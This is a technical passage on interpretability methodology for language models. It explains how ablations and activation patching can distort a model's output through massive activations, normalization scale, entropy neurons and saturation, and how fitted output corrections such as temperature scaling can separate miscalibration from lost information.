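If a component carries no information about the prompt, ablating it deletes none, so any harm must come from a misleading replacement value (spoofing). *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a near-perfect example of such a component. In the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations in a short text are thousands of times larger than the median. They occur in two fixed entries of the stream vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Over 100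 texts, the largest averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0.

The researchers set these few activations to fixed values at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the network run as usual. They report perplexity (the exponential of the loss) and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

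| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their means shows that the later layers make almost no use of the small variation around those means, though it could encode something about the text. Sun and colleagues conclude that these activations work as biases, fixed terms that the later computation relies on.

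Some other models depend on massive activations less. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Zeroing the activations raised perplexity on WikiText from 7.26 to 18,441 for LLaMA-3.2-3B and from 10.89 to 110 for Falcon-7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 for Phi-4. It barely changed perplexity for GPT-2 and OPT-6.7B. Setting the activations to their means left perplexity unchanged in all of these models. The researchers found no clear way to predict which models zeroing would harm.

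An intervention elsewhere in the network might remove massive activations by accident. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a single channel in the input to one MLP block. The block produces them when the value in that channel is extreme enough, so an ablation that brought the value back into the ordinary range would remove them.

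Part of the damage is severe miscalibration. In Owen and colleagues' test, zeroing raised the perplexity of Gemma-7B to 2.76 × 10²⁴, a loss of about 56 nats per token. Spreading probability evenly over the model's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only 12.5 nats, so at least 43 of the 56 nats are calibration error.

Removing the calibration error would not necessarily restore the model. LLaMA2-7B's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, which would average around 40 percent on these two-option and four-option tests. Changing the temperature never reorders the candidates for the next token. It can reorder longer answers, which such tests usually compare by total probability, but it can't restore distinctions between prompts that are missing from the output. The accuracy suggests that most of those distinctions are gone, although only the loss after recalibration would measure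 how much information is left.

A constant can have this effect because later layers may use it to control how they process everything else. In the simplest case, a network multiplies a signal from the prompt by a component that always equals 1. Suppose the signal is ±2.20, the logit gap of the network that is right on 90 percent of prompts. The component carries no information to delete, so the optimal constant is 1 and the loss gap is zero. Any other constant raises the loss only through spoofing. Replacing the 1 with 4 produces network A, and replacing it with −1 produces the network with the names reversed. Relabelling the output repairs either one. Replacing the 1 with 0 makes the output 50–50 on every prompt, which removes all 0.368 nats of information about the answer, and relabelling a constant output cannot recover them.

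Spoofing can cause either missing information or miscalibration, which are both states of the output. In the last replacement, the component held no information, but the output still lost all the information it had.

In a real model, massive activations exert this control through attention. Sun and colleagues found that from the layer after massive activations appear, attention heads direct most of their attention to the tokens that have them. The heads copy nearly the same content from those tokens everywhere, so it acts as a constant. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so if the massive activations vanish, the weight has to go to other tokens. The heads then mix the contents of those tokens into streams where they don't belong. This plausibly explains the collapse. It also explains why a correction at the output would fail, since the unwanted material differs from prompt to prompt.

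Li and Janson avoided this problem in their own test by leaving the first token untouched under zero ablation and optimal ablation, since nothing computed at that position depends on the prompt.

### Confidence correction by the fitted constant

One objection to optimal ablation is that its constant, which is fitted to the task, might lower the loss by adjusting the network's confidence as well as by avoiding false signals. Suppose the original network is always right and completely certain, so that the divergence from it equals the loss against the true answer. Under mean ablation, the network is right on 70 percent of prompts but gives its preferred name a probability of 98 percent, for a loss gap of 1.19. A different constant keeps the preferred name the same on every prompt but lowers its probability to 70 percent, which reduces the gap to 0.61. Li and Janson would count the difference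 of 0.58 as spoofing, although applying a single temperature to the mean-ablated network's outputs would have removed it.

The objection doesn't affect the estimate of deletion. The same constant goes into every prompt and carries no information about any of them, so deletion did not cause the 0.58, and a method that leaves it out is more accurate. The objection does limit what we can conclude from the excess. The median of 11.1 percent shows that deletion causes only a small part of the zero-ablation gap, but it doesn't show how much of the rest is misplaced confidence and how much is information that spoofing destroyed. Fitting the same correction to each ablation's output before comparing the outputs would separate the two, because any difference that disappeared would have been miscalibration.

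The fitted constant also doesn't necessarily make the network's confidence more accurate. Li and Janson fit it to the original network's output, so if the original is overconfident, the best constant reproduces that overconfidence as closely as it can. They prefer this target partly because fitting to the true answers could make the ablated network better at the task than the original, and so hide mechanisms that the original uses.

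A small gap can still hide differences on rare prompts. Zhang and colleagues replaced everything outside the hand-traced circuit for the indirect object task with optimal constants. The circuit recovered 91 percent of the model's logit difference but reproduced only 10.0 percent of its errors, compared with 15.2 percent under mean ablation. The model's errors on this task are too rare to have much weight in the average that the constants minimise. On a second task, predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, optimal constants did better than means, at 42.5 percent against 35.8 percent.

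Li and Janson also acknowledge the risk that a fitted constant may draw on mechanisms the network never used for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because idle mechanisms that could do the same job would waste the network's capacity. Recent work on other fitted interventions gives some reason for caution.

### Activations outside their normal range

Patching can also create unnatural activations, though less obviously than zeroing, because values that each come from a real run can form unnatural combinations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a disc. If the natural activations of one class fill a disc of radius r, taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. The same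 can happen with any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. In the paper's tests on real networks, three common methods all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

Some of these departures are harmless. If a weight matrix W maps a change v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and everything computed from that product stays the same. Others, which Grant and colleagues call pernicious, activate hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind.

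The researchers' example is a small network with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A if any unit is active. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or second unit but never the third, and inputs of class B activate none. The researchers take two inputs of class B and add to each the average difference between the classes. The network now assigns both to class A, one because the first unit is active, as it might be for a natural input, and the other only because the third is. An experimenter who looked only at the output would count both as evidence for the network's normal mechanism.

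Li and Janson consider "out of distribution" too coarse a test for internal components. The other neurons in a layer nearly determine each neuron's value, so almost any intervention creates a combination of values that the network never produces by itself, even when later layers process it exactly like the original. The test can also miss spoofing, in which a patch makes the network respond as if to a different prompt, because every activation may still look normal.

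Liu and Chen (2026) tested the distance measures directly in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, and set the thresholds so that the pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. Then they ran 1.4 million interventions meant to change a verb's number or a pronoun's gender. They switched the pathways off to find out which successful interventions had depended on them.

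Distance from natural activations at the site of the intervention was a poor guide to whether an intervention had succeeded through a planted pathway or a genuine one. The researchers scored each measure by how often it ranked a planted-pathway success as more abnormal than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the gender task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the planted-pathway successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

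This weakens a common safeguard. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, defends its interventions on Gemma 3 by showing that the altered activations have a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and are 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Those figures rule out gross disruption. But activations from separate natural trials usually had similarities of at least 0.997 too, so cosine similarity hardly distinguishes one trial from another.

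Liu and Chen's own test reruns the intervention with every later neuron held to the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. The test identified interventions that succeeded through planted pathways, with scores of 0.82 to 1.00, when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unnatural, scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Comparing each layer's activity with its nearest natural examples recovered part of the difference in some settings.

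Fitted interventions were especially likely to use the planted pathways. Distributed alignment search trains a direction in activation space so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. On the gender task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81 to 100 percent of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. Liu and Chen did not test optimal ablation. It also fits its replacement to the output, but it has less freedom because it uses the same constant for every prompt.

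In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. Qwen2.5-7B was the first unmodified network to yield candidates for this kind of intervention. A search barred from using the direction that normally carries the verb's number still found interventions that changed the answer, and about 30 percent of the successful ones depended on abnormal activity in later layers. Such an intervention can produce the expected answer with well-calibrated probabilities, so neither raw nor recalibrated loss would reveal the abnormal activity.

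## How an intervention changes the scale of the logits

An ablation can change a network's confidence even if the ablated component is irrelevant to the answer, because the final normalization divides by a measure of the stream vector's length. Parts of the vector that the unembedding matrix maps to zero still add to that length.

Suppose the residual stream vector has a component of 3 units along a direction that favours "John" over "Mary", and 4 units in a perpendicular direction that has no effect on any logit. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and normalization divides by this length, so the "John" component becomes 3/5, or 0.6. If an ablation removes the perpendicular component, the length falls to 3 and the normalized "John" component rises to 1. Every logit is multiplied by 5/3, the candidates keep their ranking, and a temperature of 5/3 restores the original output. Adding 12 units to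 the original vector in another perpendicular direction that has no effect on the logits raises the length to 13, which shrinks the logits and reduces the normalized "John" component to about 0.23.

Real normalization layers divide a vector by its length over the square root of its number of entries, but the square root cancels when we compare two runs. LayerNorm also adds a fixed vector β, which contributes an amount to each logit that does not scale with the rest, so in models that use β the change is only approximately a change of temperature.

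A single temperature repairs the damage only if the ignored part is the same on every prompt. Suppose it is 4 units on half of the prompts and absent on the rest, and that this makes the network well calibrated: it assigns its preferred name a probability of 90 percent when the ignored part is present and 97.5 percent when it is absent. After the ignored part is ablated, the network assigns 97.5 percent on every prompt. The loss rises from 0.221 to 0.254, and the best single temperature, 1.35, lowers it only to 0.234. The remaining increase of 0.013 is due to missing information, because the output no longer distinguishes the harder prompts from the easier ones. A component can therefore carry information about the answer without affecting which answer ranks first.

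### Entropy neurons

Trained language models contain neurons that work in much this way. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found one in the last layer of a medium-sized GPT-2 model while looking at neurons with unusually large weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably helps to lower the loss. Yet this neuron had a more uniform effect on the logits than any other neuron in the model. Since a uniform shift changes no probability, the neuron had almost no direct effect on the output probabilities.

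Gurnee and colleagues set one neuron's activation to a series of fixed values and compared the results with those for 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. Higher values sharply increased the divisor in the final normalization. The entropy of the output rose, while the rank of the correct token stayed mostly the same. They liken this to raising the temperature and call the neuron an entropy neuron. The loss fell when the model had been overconfident and rose when it had been underconfident. A neuron in the previous layer, whose output vector points in nearly the opposite direction, lowered the entropy.

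Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a neuron to a fixed value does not show what it does on ordinary text. They also saw cases in which a higher activation lowered the entropy. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* studies entropy neurons with ablations at natural activation values, and finds that in GPT-2 small they write almost entirely to directions that have almost no effect on any logit. The model's unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen of the 768 possible directions are of this kind.

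To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through the normalization, the researchers mean-ablated it twice, once letting the divisor change and once holding it fixed. Let h be the final stream vector, n the neuron's activation, n̄ its mean and w its output vector. The ablated stream is

h′ = h + (n̄ − n)·w

Write L(h; σ) for the loss when the normalization divides by σ. The total and direct effects are then

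total effect = E|L(h; σ(h)) − L(h′; σ(h′))|

direct effect = E|L(h; σ(h)) − L(h′; σ(h))|

The direct and total effects differ only in the last divisor. One minus the ratio of direct to total effect is the share of the effect that passes through that divisor.

The comparison covered six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, on 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. Both formulas average absolute changes, so a neuron that raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others can score highly even if ablating it barely changes the average loss.

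Ablating entropy neurons changes the entropy far more than it changes the predicted token. In LLaMA2-7B, the researchers mean-ablated final-layer neurons over 4,000 tokens and found a group that shifted the entropy but seldom changed the top-ranked token. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium together. The entropy fell by more than 3 percent, while the loss changed by 0.1 percent.

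The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small appears to reduce the loss from confident mistakes. *Confidence Regulation Neurons* reports that when the neuron's activation was kept from rising above its mean, the loss fell slightly on tokens that the model predicted correctly and rose on tokens where it was confidently wrong. The neuron is especially active on repeated text, which models usually predict with great confidence. When the model was given passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy, limiting the neuron's activation during the copy cut the entropy by up to 70 percent. Because the neuron's activation depends on the text, ablating it resembles the second numerical example more than the first. A single temperature could correct the average confidence but could not restore the differences between passages.

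These neurons do not account for every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions, which are often more confident. The entropy neurons were largely the same in both, with similar weights, and the paper concludes that they cannot explain the change. That conclusion is based only on weights, and the same neuron could still be active more or less often after the extra training, which would change the model's confidence.

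### Token frequency neurons

Confidence can also change independently of normalization. *Confidence Regulation Neurons* describes last-layer neurons that move the output towards or away from the token frequency distribution, which is the share of each token in text as a whole. The researchers studied them mainly in Pythia-410M, whose training data is public. When this model is less confident, its output tends to be closer to these frequencies, which are a reasonable guess when the context gives little information about the next token.

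If f(i) is the frequency of token i, such a neuron in effect adds a·ln f(i) to each logit, where a depends on its activation. The new probabilities are

p′(i) ∝ p(i) · f(i)^a

A temperature T instead gives p′(i) ∝ p(i)^(1/T), which depends only on the model's existing probabilities. Suppose a rare word's logit is 1 higher than that of a common word, and the common word is a thousand times as frequent. With a = 0.2, the common word gains 0.2 × ln 1000, or 1.38, relative to the rare one and ends up 0.38 ahead. Changing the temperature can't reverse the order of two words, so it can neither reproduce this change nor undo it.

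If an ablation shifted the output by the same multiple of ln f(i) on every prompt, subtracting that multiple would restore the original output. All of the damage would therefore be calibration error, but adjusting the temperature alone would remove at most part of it.

When neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M is more active, the model's output distribution moves closer to the overall token frequencies, even though the neuron's output vector lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. The researchers explain that the model on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants, so moving towards the true frequencies means making common tokens less likely.

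### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons act through the normalization, they should stop working in a network without it. Baroni and colleagues built such networks from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the divisor in each LayerNorm with a constant, its average over many tokens, and fine-tuned the model between replacements. Replacing all the divisors at once damaged the models beyond repair. With gradual replacement, the models had a loss only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model with LayerNorm, measured on text that contained only tokens found in the fine-tuning data.

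The networks can also be used to check direct logit attribution, a standard way to estimate how much a component adds to a logit. The method multiplies the component's output by the unembedding matrix and keeps the divisor at its original value. In the first numerical example, its estimate for the ignored part would be zero, although removing that part raises the answer part from 0.6 to 1.0. Baroni and colleagues compared the method's estimates with the actual change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted each attention head's output from the final stream. In the original GPT-2 small, the average error was 49 percent of the average true change, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 30 to 66 percent. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero, as it must be when every step from the stream to the logits is linear. The 49 percent error shows how much the divisor matters for ordinary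 attention heads, not just for specialised neurons.

In GPT-2 Medium, mean-ablating the three strongest entropy neurons changed the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. The neurons in that version still had long output vectors in directions the unembedding removes, but the divisor was constant, so those vectors could no longer affect the logits.

The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the expected calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons is only part of the cause. Ablating the top three in a fine-tuned GPT-2 small that still had LayerNorm lowered its entropy to the level of the version without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

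GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four, gave the most extreme result. On The Pile, a large, varied text collection, the version without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original. The medians were almost the same, at 1.09 and 1.01. Baroni and colleagues trace the high mean to three of the 10,000 sequences. Each contains a token or combination of tokens absent from the fine-tuning data, such as a form-feed character. After that point in the sequence, the model was so overconfident in wrong continuations that the loss on single tokens reached several hundred thousand and sometimes exceeded a million.

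Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so at least 119 of the 130 nats are calibration error. Baroni and colleagues don't report trying to correct this with a single temperature, and it would probably fail. The three sequences add roughly 128 nats to the mean loss. Dividing the logits by a temperature T reduces this to about 128/T, so a temperature of 10 would still leave nearly 13 nats, more than the loss from uniform guessing. A much higher temperature would flatten the model's good predictions on all the other sequences.

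A different relabelling would work, in which each output is replaced with a mixture of 99 percent of the original distribution and 1 percent of a uniform one. This limits the loss on any token to 15.4 nats and raises it by at most 0.01 nats. Because only three sequences in 10,000 are bad, the mean loss would fall almost to its level on the remaining text. The mean loss after temperature scaling would therefore greatly overstate how much information this model's output has lost.

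### Normalization and self-repair

Sometimes an ablation changes the output less than the component's own contribution would suggest, a phenomenon called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define a head's direct effect (DE) as the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit at the original divisor, which is what direct logit attribution calculates. Then

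self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δ is the change that the ablation causes. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda had expected later heads and MLP blocks to do nearly all of this compensating, but found that the normalization does some of it. When nothing except the final normalization comes after the ablated head, the change in the logit is

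Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

with S and S′ the divisor before and after the ablation. A head that strongly favours the correct token usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and reduces the divisor. The rest of the logit then grows.

Even a small change in the divisor matters, because it rescales the whole logit. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.25 of that, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.30, and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.255, so the logit rises by 0.045 even though the head favoured the correct token. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the normalization could have caused them.

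How often the divisor shrinks depends on the type of ablation. On the 2 percent of tokens where another head in the same layer had its largest direct effect, ablating that head shrank the divisor 91 percent of the time with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and every time with zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda put normalization's share at around 30 percent, but they advise treating this figure as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. They calculated normalization's self-repair as a percentage of the head's direct effect on each token, limited each percentage to between 0 and 100 because some were enormous, and averaged over the top 2 percent of tokens. An average of 30 percent could therefore mean that normalization makes up for about 30 percent of the direct effect on a typical token, or that it more than makes up for all of it on 30 percent of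 tokens and does nothing on the others. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

The word "repair" also overstates what normalization does. A smaller divisor only scales up the logits, without restoring any information about the prompt to the output. This scaling helps when the correct token already has the highest logit and hurts when a wrong token does. Other forms of self-repair can restore information, for example when a later head copies the name that the ablated head would have copied. Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution and cancel less of it when the head is ablated. All of these effects appear as the same upward correction in the correct token's logit.

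### Patching scores above 100 percent

Patching experiments often report a normalized score instead of a raw logit difference. The researcher runs the network on a clean prompt, on a corrupted prompt that leads to a different answer, and on the corrupted prompt again with one component's value patched in from the clean run. The score is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit difference, or gap, between the clean prompt's answer and the corrupted prompt's answer. It is 0 percent if the patch changes nothing and 100 percent if it fully restores the clean gap.

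Suppose the logit gap is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that fully restores the clean answer should score 100 percent. If the patch also shortens the residual stream vector so that every logit grows by half, the patched gap becomes 4.5 and the score becomes (4.5 + 3)/6, or 125 percent, with the extra 25 points due only to scale. The table shows how rescaling changes the score in this and other cases.

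| What the patch does | Gap at the original scale | Scale factor | Measured gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restores the answer fully | 3 | 1 | 3 | 100% |
| Restores the answer fully | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 125% |
| Restores the answer fully | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 90% |
| Restores the answer partly | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 100% |
| Has no effect on the answer | −3 | 1.5 | −4.5 | −25% |

A researcher who sees a score above 100 percent can at least tell that something unusual has happened. The fourth row is a bigger problem, because an incomplete restoration that would score 83 percent at the original scale looks perfect. The last row could lead a researcher to conclude that a component works against the answer when it only increases the norm of the residual stream.

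A score can also exceed 100 percent without a change in scale. A patch can omit the effect of components that reduce the correct answer's logit, such as the negative heads in GPT-2 small, which makes the logit gap larger than in the clean run. One can check this by comparing the final normalization's divisor in the clean and patched runs. If it is nearly the same in both, normalization cannot explain the excess.

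Small changes of scale matter most when researchers use closely spaced thresholds. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how small transformers memorise wrong answers, and extracted circuits that recovered 90, 95, 97 and 99 percent of the logit difference. With the gaps in the table, increasing the scale of the logits by just over 4 percent would raise a score from 97 to 99 percent.

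### Saturated probabilities

Probabilities cannot exceed one, so a score based on them cannot grow without limit as the logits can. But near one, probabilities hardly respond to changes in the logits. In the two-name example, lowering a logit gap of 2.20 by 2 reduces the probability of the preferred name from 90 to 55 percent. Lowering the overconfident network's gap of 8.79 by the same amount reduces it only from 99.98 to 99.89 percent. An intervention that makes a network overconfident could therefore make the network's other components look unimportant to a researcher who then ablates them one by one and measures the change in probability.

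A score that Du, Li and colleagues use for steering shows this compression. They add a direction associated with truth to a model's activations and measure how far its verdict on false statements moves towards "TRUE":

(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

Here P is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The denominator is the largest possible increase, so the score can't exceed 100 percent. If "TRUE" and "FALSE" are the only options and steering moves the logit gap from −3 to 3, the score is 95 percent. Multiplying the final gap by 1.5, which raised the patching score from 100 to 125 percent, raises this one only to 99 percent, so most of the change in scale is hidden.

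The same difficulty arises outside language models. A common test of an explanation for an image classifier is to delete the regions the explanation marks as important and measure how far the classifier's score falls. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, finds that saturation confounds this test for deepfake detectors. If the detector is almost certain that an image is fake, deleting a region it relies on may barely change the score, making a good explanation look bad. Biswas instead uses a measure based on ranking the regions, which avoids saturation but discards the size of each effect.

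### Freezing the normalization scale

The most direct remedy for changes in the divisor is to freeze it. The researcher runs the original network on a prompt, saves the divisor at each token, and uses the saved values when running the altered network on the same prompt. *Confidence Regulation Neurons* freezes the divisor to calculate the direct effect, and Baroni and colleagues describe this as common practice in interpretability research. Rushing and Nanda recommend both freezing the divisor and avoiding zero ablation to keep ablated networks closer to their normal behaviour. Some methods for finding circuits also freeze the normalization while they remove components.

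In the first numerical example, freezing the divisor at 5 keeps the answer part at 0.6 after the ignored part is removed, so the output doesn't change. This correctly shows that the ignored part favours neither name, but it misses that the network becomes more confident without that part. Freezing the divisor also makes an entropy neuron look almost useless, even though the model relies on it to avoid large losses on confident mistakes. Running the ablation once with the divisor frozen and once with it recomputed avoids this error, and the difference between the two results shows how much of the effect depends on the divisor.

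Freezing also lets information from the original run into the altered one. In the second numerical example, the saved divisor reflects a stream length of 5 on the harder prompts and 3 on the easier ones. A researcher who ablates the ignored part but reuses these divisors gets exactly the original output, with 90 percent on the harder prompts and 97.5 percent on the easier ones. The ablation appears to have no effect, although the ignored part was the only thing that distinguished the two kinds of prompt. Using one average divisor for all prompts would prevent the leak but also remove the differences in scale that the rest of the network normally produces.

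Where the researcher freezes the normalization also matters. Every attention and MLP layer in GPT-2 normalizes its input, so shortening the residual stream early in the network also rescales everything else that later layers receive. Because those layers are nonlinear, this rescaling can change what they compute as well as how strongly they affect the output. Freezing only the final divisor leaves these earlier effects in place.

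An intervention can change the scale of the logits even when every divisor is frozen. If several heads write along the answer direction and an ablation removes half of their combined output, the answer part in the first example falls from 3 to 1.5. Dividing by the frozen 5 then gives 0.3 instead of 0.6, and every logit halves. The ranking of the names doesn't change, and a temperature of one half restores the original output. Detecting this kind of rescaling requires fitting a correction to the output itself, because no adjustment to the normalization would reveal it.

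## Recalibrating the output of an intervened network

A researcher can find out how much of a rise in loss is miscalibration by keeping the altered network fixed and fitting a correction to its output. The correction maps the network's probabilities to new ones without using the prompt or the activations. It can therefore change how confident a prediction is, but it cannot distinguish two prompts that produced the same output.

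### The procedure

1. Split the prompts into a fitting set and a test set.
2. Run the altered network on the fitting set and save the log-probability of every possible answer, along with the correct answer.
3. Choose the correction's parameters to minimise the cross-entropy on these saved outputs.
4. Run the altered network on the test set and compute the loss twice, once on the output as it comes out and once after the correction.
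5. Do the same for the unaltered network on the same prompts, fitting a new correction of the same kind.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested the calibration of unaltered models in a similar way. They split the texts into two halves, keeping each text whole because predictions within a text are not independent, and used each half once for fitting and once for scoring.

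Skipping the fifth step biases the comparison in favour of the altered network. If an ablation turns the overconfident network A into B, B's recalibrated loss of 0.611 is lower than A's raw loss of 0.879 but higher than A's recalibrated loss of 0.325.

The procedure yields four losses. Write L and L′ for the raw losses of the original and altered networks, and L_c and L′_c for their losses after correction. Then

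L′ − L = (L′_c − L_c) + [(L′ − L′_c) − (L − L_c)]

The first part estimates the rise in refinement error and the second the rise in calibration error.

A researcher who wants to match the original network rather than the correct answers can fit the correction by minimising the KL divergence between the original network's probabilities and the corrected ones. This requires no labels, but the scoring in step 4 must then also use the original network's probabilities as the target.

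Fitting a temperature takes little computation. Berta and colleagues point out that the cross-entropy is a convex function of β = 1/T, so its slope is zero at only one point, which they find by bisection. At that point, the average logit of the correct answers equals the average that the corrected probabilities predict. If the correct answers' average logit is higher than predicted, the network is underconfident and β has to rise.

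### Four corrections

Let q(i) be the probability that the network gives to answer i. Each of the following corrections computes new logits from the log-probabilities and passes them through softmax. The last two columns show the number of fitted parameters.

| Correction | New logit of answer i | Two answers | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | ln q(i) / T | 1 | 1 |
| Scale and shift | a · ln q(i) + b(i) | 3 | 50,001 |
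| Vector scaling | a(i) · ln q(i) + b(i) | 4 | 100,000 |
| Matrix scaling | Σ W(i,j) · ln q(j) + b(i) | 6 | 2,500,050,000 |

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, so one of the offsets b(i) can always stay at zero. With two answers, scale and shift therefore needs only two numbers, a scale and an offset for the gap between the logits, and is known as Platt scaling. Matrix scaling has six numbers in this case, but three are redundant.

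The formulas use log-probabilities instead of raw logits so that the correction depends only on information in the network's predicted probabilities. Two prompts can have the same probabilities but logits that differ by a constant. Vector scaling applied to those logits would multiply the constant by a different a(i) for each token, and so give the two prompts different outputs.

For a large vocabulary, a researcher can also use a correction with few parameters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a two-parameter correction. If p is the probability of the top-ranked token, the correction replaces its log-odds with a · ln(p/(1 − p)) + b and rescales all other tokens in proportion. It can't detect errors in the relative probabilities of those other tokens. A researcher could instead fit a temperature and a single multiple of the log token frequencies, which would suit an ablation of token frequency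 neurons.

### What each correction preserves

An invertible correction preserves the information an output carries about the answer, because the original output can be recovered from the corrected one. Scaling by a positive temperature is invertible and also keeps the candidates in the same order, so accuracy stays the same and any change in loss must come from confidence.

Scale and shift with a positive scale is also invertible, because a reader who knows the offsets can subtract them, but it can change which answer comes first. If the network gives "John" 60 percent and "Mary" 40 percent, an offset of 1 in favour of "Mary" moves John's lead in log-probability from 0.41 to −0.59. Vector scaling with positive scales behaves the same way, but scales of mixed sign can destroy information. For two answers with scales of 1 and −1, outputs of 80 and 20 percent for "John" lead to the same corrected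 output. Matrix scaling can remove all information about the prompt, since a matrix of zeros gives every prompt the same prediction.

A correction that discards information can only make the recalibrated loss overestimate the refinement error, because no function of the output can have a loss below that error.

Choosing a temperature separately for each input is more dangerous. In the earlier example, a network was right on 90 percent of harder prompts and 97.5 percent of easier ones, but an ablation made it state 97.5 percent confidence on all of them. A single temperature lowered its loss from 0.254 to 0.234 nats, which is its refinement error. Using a higher temperature for the harder prompts could bring the loss back to 0.221. That further reduction of 0.013 nats would come from whatever computed the temperature, because the altered network's output no longer distinguishes the two kinds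 of prompt.

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) improves the calibration of chat models with a learned transformer layer that sets the temperature. The best version of this layer has the same design as the chat model's own layers. The method suits a product that needs reliable probabilities. If it were used to measure what an ablation removed, the result would reflect both the information left in the damaged network and what the new layer had learned.

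The temperature can still depend on the researcher's choice of intervention, as long as that choice doesn't depend on the prompt. It can also depend on the output, since the result is then an ordinary relabelling.

### Loss after temperature scaling as an upper bound

The refinement error is the lowest loss that any relabelling can reach. Temperature scaling searches only some of the relabellings, so the lowest loss it finds can't be below the minimum over all of them. The size of the excess follows from an identity that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use. For any fixed correction g,

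loss after g = refinement error + E[KL(C‖g(S))]

where S is the network's output and C again stands for the true frequencies of the answers given that output. The last term is the calibration error that g leaves behind. It is never negative, so apart from sampling error, the loss after temperature scaling is an upper bound on the refinement error. The drop in loss that the correction achieves is likewise a lower bound on the original calibration error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues stress that a small drop does not prove good calibration, because the correction may be of the wrong kind.

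In the two-name example, the bound is exact for some kinds of damage and loose for others. In a new case, an ablation raises the logit of "John" by 2.20 on every prompt. This raises the probability of "John" from 90 to 98.8 percent on some prompts and from 10 to 50 percent on others.

| Altered network | Raw loss | After temperature scaling | After scale and shift (positive scale) | Refinement error |
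|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: logit gap multiplied by four | 0.879 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| "John" raised by 2.20 | 0.572 | 0.509 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Names reversed | 2.083 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| B: right on 70 percent | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.611 |

In the second row, a temperature of 2 restores the 90 percent predictions but leaves the 50 percent ones unchanged. A researcher who relied on temperature would report 0.184 nats of missing information when none is missing. Fitting a single offset removes the error. Correcting the third row requires a method that can swap the names, such as scale and shift with a scale of −1.

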